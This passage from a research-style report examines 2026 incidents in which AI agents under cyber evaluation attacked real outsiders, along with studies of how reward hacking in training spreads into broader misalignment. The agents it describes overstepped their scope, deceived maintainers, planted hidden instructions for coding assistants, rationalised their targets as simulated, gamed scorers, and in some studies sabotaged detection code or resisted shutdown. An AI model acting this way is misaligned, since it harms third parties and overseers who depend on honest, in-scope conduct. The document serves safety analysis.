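An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. OpenAI's models have solved 78 percent of the tasks at least once, although the benchmark's developers think only 60 to 70 percent are possible. The developers may have been too pessimistic, but some correct answers may also have come from an unintended route, since OpenAI's scorer did not check which flaw an agent had used.

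The ratio of 47 probably exaggerates how much the impossibility of a task in itself makes an agent more likely to cheat. An agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, while one with an impossible task keeps working and has more time to come across the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to take part. It had also trained the research model to be persistent, and says its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. An impossible task, a large reasoning allowance and persistence all lead an agent to search its surroundings for longer.

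Other tests also suggest that impossible tasks don't fully explain why agents go out of scope. Claude Opus 4.8 usually stayed in scope on ScopeBench's impossible tasks, but cheated on some solvable tasks in the Dreadnode study. An agent given an impossible task has no permitted way to succeed, but it can still report that it failed.

Some of OpenAI's agents may have stopped when they recognised that a route was out of scope. There were at least 20,000 agents, and if they were spread evenly over the benchmark, more than 4,000 had one of the unsolved tasks, over three times as many as ever used the board. The investigators' records cover only agents that had some contact with the board, so they would probably omit an agent that considered cheating, decided it was out of scope and reported failure, as well as one that cheated alone. The 90 percent that joined the attack had already spent hours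 among agents trying to defeat the scorer, and they may have been much more willing to cross another line than an agent working by itself.

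## What happens when agents misjudge what is in scope?

Agents that misjudge their scope can attack outsiders while treating them as part of an exercise. In several 2026 incidents, agents described real systems as part of the test, or the operator had not prohibited what they did. In the Hugging Face attack, however, many agents wrote that their target was out of scope.

An agent can be wrong about whether a system is real and about whether the operator permits an attack on it. A simulated machine can be off limits, as the scorer usually is, and a real one can be in scope if its owner has hired a tester. So an agent that mistakes a real person for a simulated character still needs a reason to think the operator wants that character attacked.

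### AISI's incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking requests. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then found 19 unsanctioned actions in the records. The totals imply the following split:

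| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a timeline of about a day and a half from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words related to its task. It found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge, and proposed a change to it containing malicious code.

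The agent used invented identities to press for approval, emailed the project's maintainers under false names, and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages. One suspicious outsider tested the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to post a favourable review. It planned to delay the review by a few minutes to make it look independent.

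This concealment shows that the agent expected the maintainer to reject the code if the maintainer understood it. It doesn't prove that the agent knew it was dealing with real people, since a player in a hacking game might deceive a simulated maintainer in the same way.

AISI found no evidence that the attempts caused harm, but it acknowledged that some came close to succeeding and that human vigilance had stopped them. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found these messages and reused the accounts it had left behind, so the decisions to leave the scope in the table's nine Mythos 5 runs were not all independent.

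The agents' list of permitted networks did not include GitHub, but AISI had not explained the internet access or banned social engineering. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. An agent could still have inferred from the list that a public website was not a target, especially since it had found the project through its own keyword search rather than through anything in the range.

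### Whether Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer was real

AISI was initially unsure what Mythos 5 understood, partly because the agent had called its targets "personas", which suggests that it took them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agent's behaviour this mistake explained in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

A model can process only so much text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue or asked it direct questions about the maintainer. When it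 continued, another model simulated the results of its commands, so nothing reached the internet.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it went on attacking in all 25 trials, even with all 16 additions. Preparing an attack counted as attacking. The researchers then added a section to the summary that said not to attack, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

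Giving the model facts about the maintainer therefore did not visibly change its behavior, while an explicit prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 trials. This is hard to explain if a false belief alone drove the attack. It also suggests that AISI's missing rule mattered. However, the researchers put their prohibition in the model's notes, and a model might take one more seriously in the operator's instructions.

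Mythos 5 could work out that the attack was wrong when asked, but its answers don't quite establish that it "knew" the maintainer was real while it was attacking. A direct question draws attention to something the model might otherwise never consider. Across the models that attacked, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs.

Its arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often bad. In about 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes argued that the maintainer must be staged because a real contest would never authorise an attack on an outsider. This assumes that the attack was part of the contest. It also cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation,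 although the date was correct.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's conclusions depend partly on what would let it finish the task acceptably, not just on the evidence. They note that every invalid argument they found favoured simulation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, so invalid arguments were always more likely to favour simulation.

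Their other findings are more persuasive. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of ability does not explain them well. It also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as it got further into the task, though it had found no good evidence for this. The researchers suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions helped them complete tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

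Other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 often continued the attack even though they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the others.

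### When the operator said that nothing was real

AISI knew that its agents had internet access. Anthropic, by contrast, had incorrectly told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations.

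All six took place in test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had asked the models to find a flag but had not limited where they could look. A model that believed everything was simulated therefore had a fairly good reason to think everything was in scope.

In one of Irregular's scenarios, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one on the internet and attacked that instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's working data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company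 must be part of the exercise.

Opus 4.7 had a good excuse for starting, since Anthropic, its operator, had in effect given it a real company's name and told it that no real company was within reach. PTES's rule that testers must verify who owns each target is meant to catch this sort of error. But the model no longer had that excuse once it recognised a working business, because Anthropic's description of the network was then plainly false and the model could no longer use it to judge what Anthropic permitted.

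In Mythos 5's scenario, a fictional company's instructions told new programmers to install a piece of software from PyPI, a public registry, but no software of that name existed. Before acting, the model considered publishing malicious software under that name and reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine authorities that had certified its connections. Here too, it treated the date as proof that the environment was staged.

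The software was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Mythos 5 had also worked hard to register a PyPI account, even trying to find money for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised from this effort that the registry was real.

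An unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the challenge, concluded that the target was real and ended the attack. This was better than what the other two models did, but it stopped only after the break-in.

| Case | What the operator had said | Sign that the target was real | What the agent did |
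|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, AISI | Which networks to attack, with no rule on social engineering | A public project with no link to the range | Called the people "personas" and continued |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Simulation, no internet, no limit on where to look | A company's working systems | Recognised this and continued |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | The same | A functioning public registry | Considered that it might be real, then continued |
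| Research model, Anthropic | The same | An unrelated cloud account | Stopped after breaking in |

The research model was the newest of the three Anthropic models. The company says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns that these were separate incidents, not a controlled comparison. Greater capability alone is not a reliable remedy. Anthropic's risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, called it the company's best-aligned release to date, but Anthropic added that the model's greater capability made it better at getting around restrictions.

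Meta disclosed a related incident on 5 August. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a capture-the-flag test and compromised an outside organisation, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Cyber Daily reports that the model made several changes to the organisation's systems. Irregular also ran this test and blamed the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The model may therefore have misunderstood its surroundings in the same way as Claude, but a shared network fault is not evidence that it reasoned in the same way or ignored signs that its target was real.

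In September, Google said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems, according to NBC News. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the Google and Meta cases as evidence that attacks on real targets are not confined to one developer's models. The cases are good evidence of that, but the number of systems a model entered cannot show whether it misunderstood its scope or disregarded it.

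### What GPT-6 Astra's prompt permitted

To measure how common such attacks are, AISI built a simulation that could not harm anyone. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent resumes a difficult hacking task after a long series of failures. In each, internet access appears to have been left on incidentally. Another model simulates the result of every command, including replies from the maintainers of open-source projects.

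Each prompt named certain subnetworks as in scope. In one published example, the agent had to read a file on a particular machine. The prompt put two subnetworks in scope and excluded the agent's own subnetwork and the scoring machine, but it did not mention the public internet. Separate instructions told the agent not to give up if its first approach failed, which is common advice in such tests. The next steps suggested in the summary of earlier failures did not include attacking a supplier.

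Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It typically found a component of the target whose name matched or resembled that of a public project, and proposed to reach the target through that project. OpenAI's hacking safeguards were off, and Souly and colleagues think the safeguards would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

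An agent could argue that the prompt permitted these attacks because it listed what was excluded and the internet was not on that list. This is a poor reading, since there would be little point in naming two subnetworks as in scope if everything else were too. A single sentence can rule it out, and Souly and colleagues tried one: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The most severe form of attack fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing.

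Most of Astra's attacks in those scenarios therefore seem to have depended on an omission in the prompt, though that omission doesn't explain the four remaining attacks. This is encouraging for operators because the missing sentence is easy to add, but it's also worrying because the sentence only states what a sensible reader would already have assumed, and the model did not assume it.

Astra also asked for permission in 82 percent of runs in these ten scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The agent software answered every question with an automatic message, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and Astra treated this as permission in 44 percent of runs. A human tester might reasonably take that reply from a client as a yes. Astra had less excuse when it wrote that the message was probably automatic and went ahead anyway. Operators who leave agents unattended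 could avoid the ambiguity with a default reply saying that nobody is available and the request is refused.

The main reason to doubt these results is that Astra often noticed the simulation, and a model that thinks nobody can be hurt may behave worse than it would on a real network. In their later comparison of eight models on the same kind of test, Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89 percent of runs Astra stated that its command results were fabricated. It was right, but not always based on good evidence. It once dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it had counted 63 characters.

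Souly and colleagues reply that the attacks were out of scope whether or not the targets were real. They are right, so the simulation is a sound test of whether Astra follows a stated scope, though it is weaker evidence of how often Astra would harm someone.

The comparison of eight models also recorded why agents that never completed an attack held back:

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery of malicious code | Main stated reason for not completing the attack |
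|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about obstacles, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that attacking would be wrong. Its record is hard to interpret, though, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models may have better judgement about scope or may just be better at recognising when AISI is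 testing it.

### Misconfiguration or misjudgement

Many security specialists saw little in the July incidents that needed a new explanation. Willison was surprised that AISI had given its agents unrestricted internet access, but he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets with the filters off. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reproduces a similar comment that models have read many reports of social engineering and nobody should be surprised when they try it. Irregular stressed that the Meta case involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack. In July, Anthropic called its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

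A properly sealed test range would have protected the maintainer, the companies and the users of PyPI regardless of what any model thought about them. Anthropic also thinks a prompt that clearly stated the scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

It is less convincing as an account of why the agents acted as they did. AISI's faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found that in some runs the agent transgressed even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The task was hard, so the agent may not have been able to solve it that way, but it did have a permitted approach to follow.

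The difference between models supports the same conclusion. AISI gave all seven internet access, and five took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs. The July figures alone are not conclusive, because some models may have lacked the skill to try and the reuse of old accounts inflates the count for later agents. The replications are stronger evidence because they put different models in the same situation, and attack rates ranged from zero to 60 percent.

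Anthropic's defence rested on what Claude believed. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this defence needs more careful thought when a model engages in motivated reasoning. If a model concludes that its target is simulated because that belief lets it carry on, the belief is part of the failure and can't excuse it. The objection applies well to Mythos 5, which had already worked out that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but less well to the early stages of the other runs, where the models had accepted what Anthropic told them.

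Anthropic has since moved towards this view. In August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to take harmful actions. A September assessment added a fourth incident with the same cause, an unintended internet connection in a range from the same partner. For that assessment, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records and found no other case as severe. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* presents the new assessment as contradicting the July explanation. That seems fair with regard to emphasis, although both accounts include the misconfiguration.

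The two explanations are compatible, since the misconfiguration put real people within reach and the agent's judgement determined what it did to them. But they lead to different precautions. Closing the network doesn't help when a client has hired an agent to test a live system, where outsiders are always within reach. Monitoring may not help much either if the monitor relies on the agent's explanation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

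Models also make this mistake outside test ranges. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement of its internal deployment traffic, in which models appeared to believe they were in a simulation 0.76 percent of the time. They therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

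## Does training agents to exploit flaws teach them to exploit their own limits?

Training an agent to exploit flaws probably doesn't teach it to exploit its own limits if the operator asked for the exploits. But rewarding an agent for breaking one limit can make it more likely to break others, and an agent learning to hack has many chances to earn such rewards. The evidence comes mostly from studies of coding tasks and from OpenAI's review of its own training. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on authorised break-ins and then measured whether it respects its operator's limits less.

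### A general habit or a conditional rule

An agent rewarded for breaking into a practice server might learn a general habit of getting around obstacles, or it might learn that exploiting a flaw is acceptable only when the operator has authorised it. Both lessons would earn the same reward on every authorised task, so a developer would have to change the training or test the agent outside those tasks to tell them apart.

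| Test | Prediction if agents learn a general habit | Prediction if agents learn a conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Train on authorised break-ins, then set an ordinary task with a weak scorer | The agent exploits the scorer more than before | The agent exploits it about as often as before |
| Train two agents on the same exploits, but give only one of them permission | Both behave alike afterwards | The agent without permission breaks more limits |
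| Remove the permission after training | The exploits continue | The exploits mostly stop |

An agent could also learn the wrong rule for when a break-in is allowed. If every authorised break-in during training came with a prompt about security research, the agent might treat any mention of security research as permission. It would behave correctly in training but might later attack something without authorisation.

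### What OpenAI found in its training runs

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the training records of the models involved for earlier signs of the same behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original program. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it reach the hidden copy, which it pasted into its submission. The submission earned a reward, so training reinforced the copying.

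OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." The reward may therefore have reinforced both the copying and the agent's quick dismissal of its own doubt about permission.

In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site and set its "updated" time to a particular value, which the interface didn't allow. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser ran with full administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It also received a reward.

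This agent's workaround was easier to justify than copying the library, although the reward didn't distinguish between the two. The library task ruled out access to the original, so copying it defeated the purpose. The posting task required a result that the interface couldn't produce, and the operator might have been happy to get it another way.

Neither agent was working on a hacking task, so agents can learn to get around limits in ordinary work without anyone teaching them to hack. OpenAI found that agents probed limits especially often when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. It tries to fix faulty tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to catch them all.

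Faulty tasks can have a disproportionate effect because of how training assigns credit. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the agent attempts the same task several times. Training compares the reward $r_i$ for each attempt with the group's average $\bar{r}$ and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

The larger $A_i$ is, the more strongly training reinforces attempt $i$. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, one of which uses a forbidden shortcut, and that success earns 1 and failure 0. If the shortcut and six honest attempts succeed, $A_i$ for the shortcut is about 0.38. If the task is impossible to do honestly and only the shortcut succeeds, it is about 2.65, seven times as much. OpenAI may calculate credit differently, but any method that compares attempts this way reinforces a shortcut most when honest attempts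 fail.

OpenAI's monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, detected increasing out-of-bounds probing during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. In May, agents in training had already left each other notes asking for missing files and found a way onto the internet. The research model trained during this period, so some of what its agents did in July repeated what agents had done in training.

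The notes may also show agents carrying a permitted behaviour into situations where it wasn't permitted. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that agents without the tool generalised from this training when they improvised their own channels. During the run that OpenAI examined, unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. If OpenAI is right, its agents learned that collaboration is rewarded but not that it needs permission. This is the strongest hint in OpenAI's account that agents trained to hack with authorisation could also come to hack without it.

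These are observations from one developer's runs. OpenAI did not compare the research model with an otherwise identical model that was never rewarded for shortcuts, so probing could have increased because the agents became more capable or more persistent. OpenAI also chose which run to examine after its model had caused trouble. The company says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the attack. The habit also depended on instructions, and those that OpenAI gives its public products could reduce such attacks more than a hundredfold.

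OpenAI also admits that it often wants an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training. A developer who punished every unexpected solution would discourage creative ones like Move 37 as well as abuses like the stolen library. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, also describes a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments, and lists leaked solutions and existing answers online among the things agents can exploit.

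### The same code with and without permission

Controlled experiments can vary permission while keeping the behaviour fixed. Betley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergent Misalignment*, using insecure code rather than break-ins. They trained GPT-4o further to imitate example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. In 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about.

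The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended, while the original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. This model did not become broadly misaligned. They suggested that the legitimate purpose explains the assistant's answer without any bad intent, so the training does not push the model toward a malicious character.

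The result favours the conditional rule, because both models practised writing the same code. But in the original experiment, the assistant deceived and harmed its own user. A hacking agent that attacks an authorised target does what its user wants, so the teaching control is the better comparison for authorised hacking. The original experiment is closer to an agent that cheats its operator.

Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied cheating more directly in *School of Reward Hacks*. They collected over a thousand examples of short, harmless tasks in which the prompt revealed a weak scoring method and the answer exploited it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes one such task, a thank-you note that earned points for phrases like "grateful". After training on these examples, models hacked rewards in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. The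 trained GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship and tried to avoid shutdown.

A general habit would predict the preference for weak graders, but the talk of dictatorship is harder to explain as a lesson about scoring. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the misalignment after training on reward hacking, but also produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which doesn't teach a model to break rules. Broad misbehaviour after narrow training therefore doesn't prove that the model drew a general conclusion about limits.

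The size of these effects is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a measured rate of emergent misalignment depends on the training examples, the model, the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. Fine-tuning can damage a model's general ability, and this damage is easy to mistake for misalignment.

### Learning to cheat by trial and error

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model what to do, but agents usually learn to hack their rewards by discovering something that works. Denison and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on a series of easily gamed tasks rewrote its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, though it had not been trained to do so. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used much more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

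Researchers told a model about possible reward hacks, either in its prompt or through specially written documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. They chose tasks they knew a model could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to behave well only to hide other goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of attempts.

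Ordinary safety training on conversations repaired the model's behaviour in conversations but not in agentic tasks, which are the ones that matter to anyone deploying a hacking agent.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the main result outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. These models also became more willing to frame a colleague for misconduct or blackmail someone to prevent monitoring. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

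This is good evidence that cheating during training can spread to other kinds of misconduct. It doesn't settle whether authorised hacking would do the same, because the model's prompt described the cheats without permitting them. Both studies therefore also trained models that had permission to cheat.

### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from bad behaviour by permitting or requesting that behaviour in the training prompt. Suppose a model can cheat the tests in a set of coding tasks. The developer adds a sentence to each prompt saying that the only goal is to pass the tests and that cheating is acceptable. During training, the model cheats and earns its reward as before. After training, the developer removes the sentence and checks whether the model still cheats and whether it misbehaves in other settings.

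Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to how much training has to change the model. To learn to cheat without being asked, a model must become more inclined to cheat in general. If the prompt already asks for cheating, the model can produce the rewarded answer by following instructions, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour elsewhere. The prompt has to describe the cheating for this to work. A similar-looking prompt that said only that the model writes code for users gave no protection.

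In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model entirely on code that passed the one visible test but failed others. When the training prompt asked for such code, the model learned to cheat less and solved more problems correctly. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the difference between training and test prompts alone doesn't explain the gain.

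In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole almost every time while an inoculation prompt was present and almost never after it was removed, as the conditional-rule hypothesis predicts. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that one line permitting cheating reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, although the models still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases during training. In Jose and Stastny's replication, models that cheated with permission scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

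Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way to find and repair weaknesses in training tasks, and trained the model on them before it learned to cheat. The model came to approve of reward hacking, even when challenged. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models that had received no permission. Its training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

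They argue that the documents failed because they had to override an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour. This may be less of a problem for authorised hacking, since people already write about penetration testing as a legitimate profession. But their result gives developers reason to doubt that a general lesson about ethical hacking will be enough, since the permission that worked was in the task prompt.

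Even successful inoculation can leave the narrow behaviour in place. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This largely prevented broad misalignment, but the models still wrote insecure code once the prompt was removed. By analogy, a hacking agent could avoid becoming generally malicious and still attack scorers.

### When the permission becomes a trigger

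Inoculation can also leave a model misaligned only when a prompt resembles its training context. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the teaching control from the insecure-code experiment. GPT-4.1 models trained on it still looked harmless when asked ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned when the same questions came with a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3 percent.

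A simpler experiment shows how a model can link bad behaviour to a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish or seafood. One of these models answered ordinary questions safely, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The harmful behaviour had spread well beyond fish recipes without becoming general.

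Further good training may hide such a condition without removing it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study by OpenAI, found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and found almost no misalignment in ordinary conversation. When the model had to put its answer in a code template, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41 percent.

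This is an awkward problem for hacking agents because a training prompt that authorises an attack for a legitimate security test resembles a real client's rules of engagement. An agent could pass every test in ordinary conversation and still misbehave when it reads the client's authorisation.

The risk may be lower in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers it had generated itself, the original permission triggered misalignment in 11.6 percent of answers, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. Prompts that only resembled the permission triggered no misalignment. But self-generated answers did not help every model, and these experiments only imitated reinforcement learning.

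### Permission to attack the target is not permission to attack the scorer

An authorised hacking task resembles inoculation because the prompt calls for an exploit before training rewards one, but the two permit different exploits. One training prompt in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes the instruction to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". A milder version makes passing the grading script the model's only goal. Both prompts permit the model to exploit the scorer, which the operator in a hacking task forbids.

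A hacking task can therefore reward two different kinds of exploit, and the studies suggest different results for each:

| What earns the reward | What the prompt says about it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit of the target | Requested | The teaching control, which showed little misalignment under ordinary prompts |
| An exploit of the scorer | Forbidden or not mentioned | MacDiarmid and colleagues, and Jose and Stastny, who found that misconduct spread |
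| An exploit of the scorer | Permitted | Inoculation prompting, which usually let the cheating continue but limited its spread |

The first row is reassuring about authorised break-ins, but developers cannot be sure that training will reward only those, since a scorer that checks only the flag also rewards stolen flags. As the agent gets better at finding flaws in the target, it will probably get better at finding flaws in the scorer and the sandbox too. Hacking practice could indirectly teach an agent to break its limits by helping it discover violations that earn reward.

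A developer could move these cases to the third row by also permitting attacks on the scorer, but this would be a bad idea when the agent is a capable hacker. The permission would make the agent practise attacking its own evaluator, and inoculation does not contain attacks during training. OpenAI's agents reached the internet from training runs, so a broad permission could put outsiders at risk before the developer could remove it.

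It seems better to ensure that the forbidden exploit earns no reward. For *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi had a "hack agent" search the training tasks for ways to cheat, repeating the search until the agent found no more that worked in any task. It uncovered many exploits that nobody had noticed during training. This agent had permission to attack the scorer, but its job was to find weaknesses before other agents could earn rewards from them. A stronger agent might still find more.

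OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the eight-attempt example, an honest report on the impossible task would now receive some reward, and the shortcut would receive less if the grader detected it. OpenAI has not yet published evidence that these graders reduce attacks by hacking agents.

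### When training rewards what a rule forbids

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether teaching a model good rules first would protect it from bad rewards later. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and trained some copies to follow five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Then they trained the models with rewards for breaking those rules.

One experiment rewarded answers to harmful requests only when the requests were written as maths problems, and penalised answers to the same requests in plain language. In the original model, the rate of harmful answers to the maths versions rose from 8 to 82 percent within 60 training steps. The rate barely rose for plain requests, though it rose somewhat for requests written as code. The model had learned a conditional rule that extended slightly beyond maths. Its training had included both rewarded and penalised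 cases, whereas a hacking task may never penalise out-of-scope actions.

The models that had learned the five rules resisted for longer, but by the end of training they gave harmful answers about as often as the original model. They were more likely to argue first that their rules did not apply, for instance because a makeshift blade was "just a small weapon". They argued this way before 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the original model.

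This result lends some support to Järviniemi and colleagues' suspicion about Mythos 5, whose arguments for treating real people as simulated helped it finish its task. Rewarding a model for breaking a rule can teach it to find reasons why the rule doesn't count. But the experiment tested harmful requests in a small model, so it doesn't establish that this happened in Mythos 5, only that it can happen.

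In their other experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks. The original model's cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent on new programming problems that no honest answer could pass, but only slightly on a set of software repairs and on the short tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*. A fully general habit of cheating should have spread further. Models that had learned never to game an evaluation still learned to cheat on code, even when training continued to reward the five rules on other prompts. However, they cheated less than the original model on the short tasks, so the rule kept some of its effect outside coding.

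This gives operators a reason not to rely on a written limit that training has repeatedly rewarded agents for crossing. CAISI warns evaluators about unenforced rules, and these could do more lasting damage in training than in a test, because training gives the agent practice at disregarding such rules.

### The missing experiment on hacking tasks

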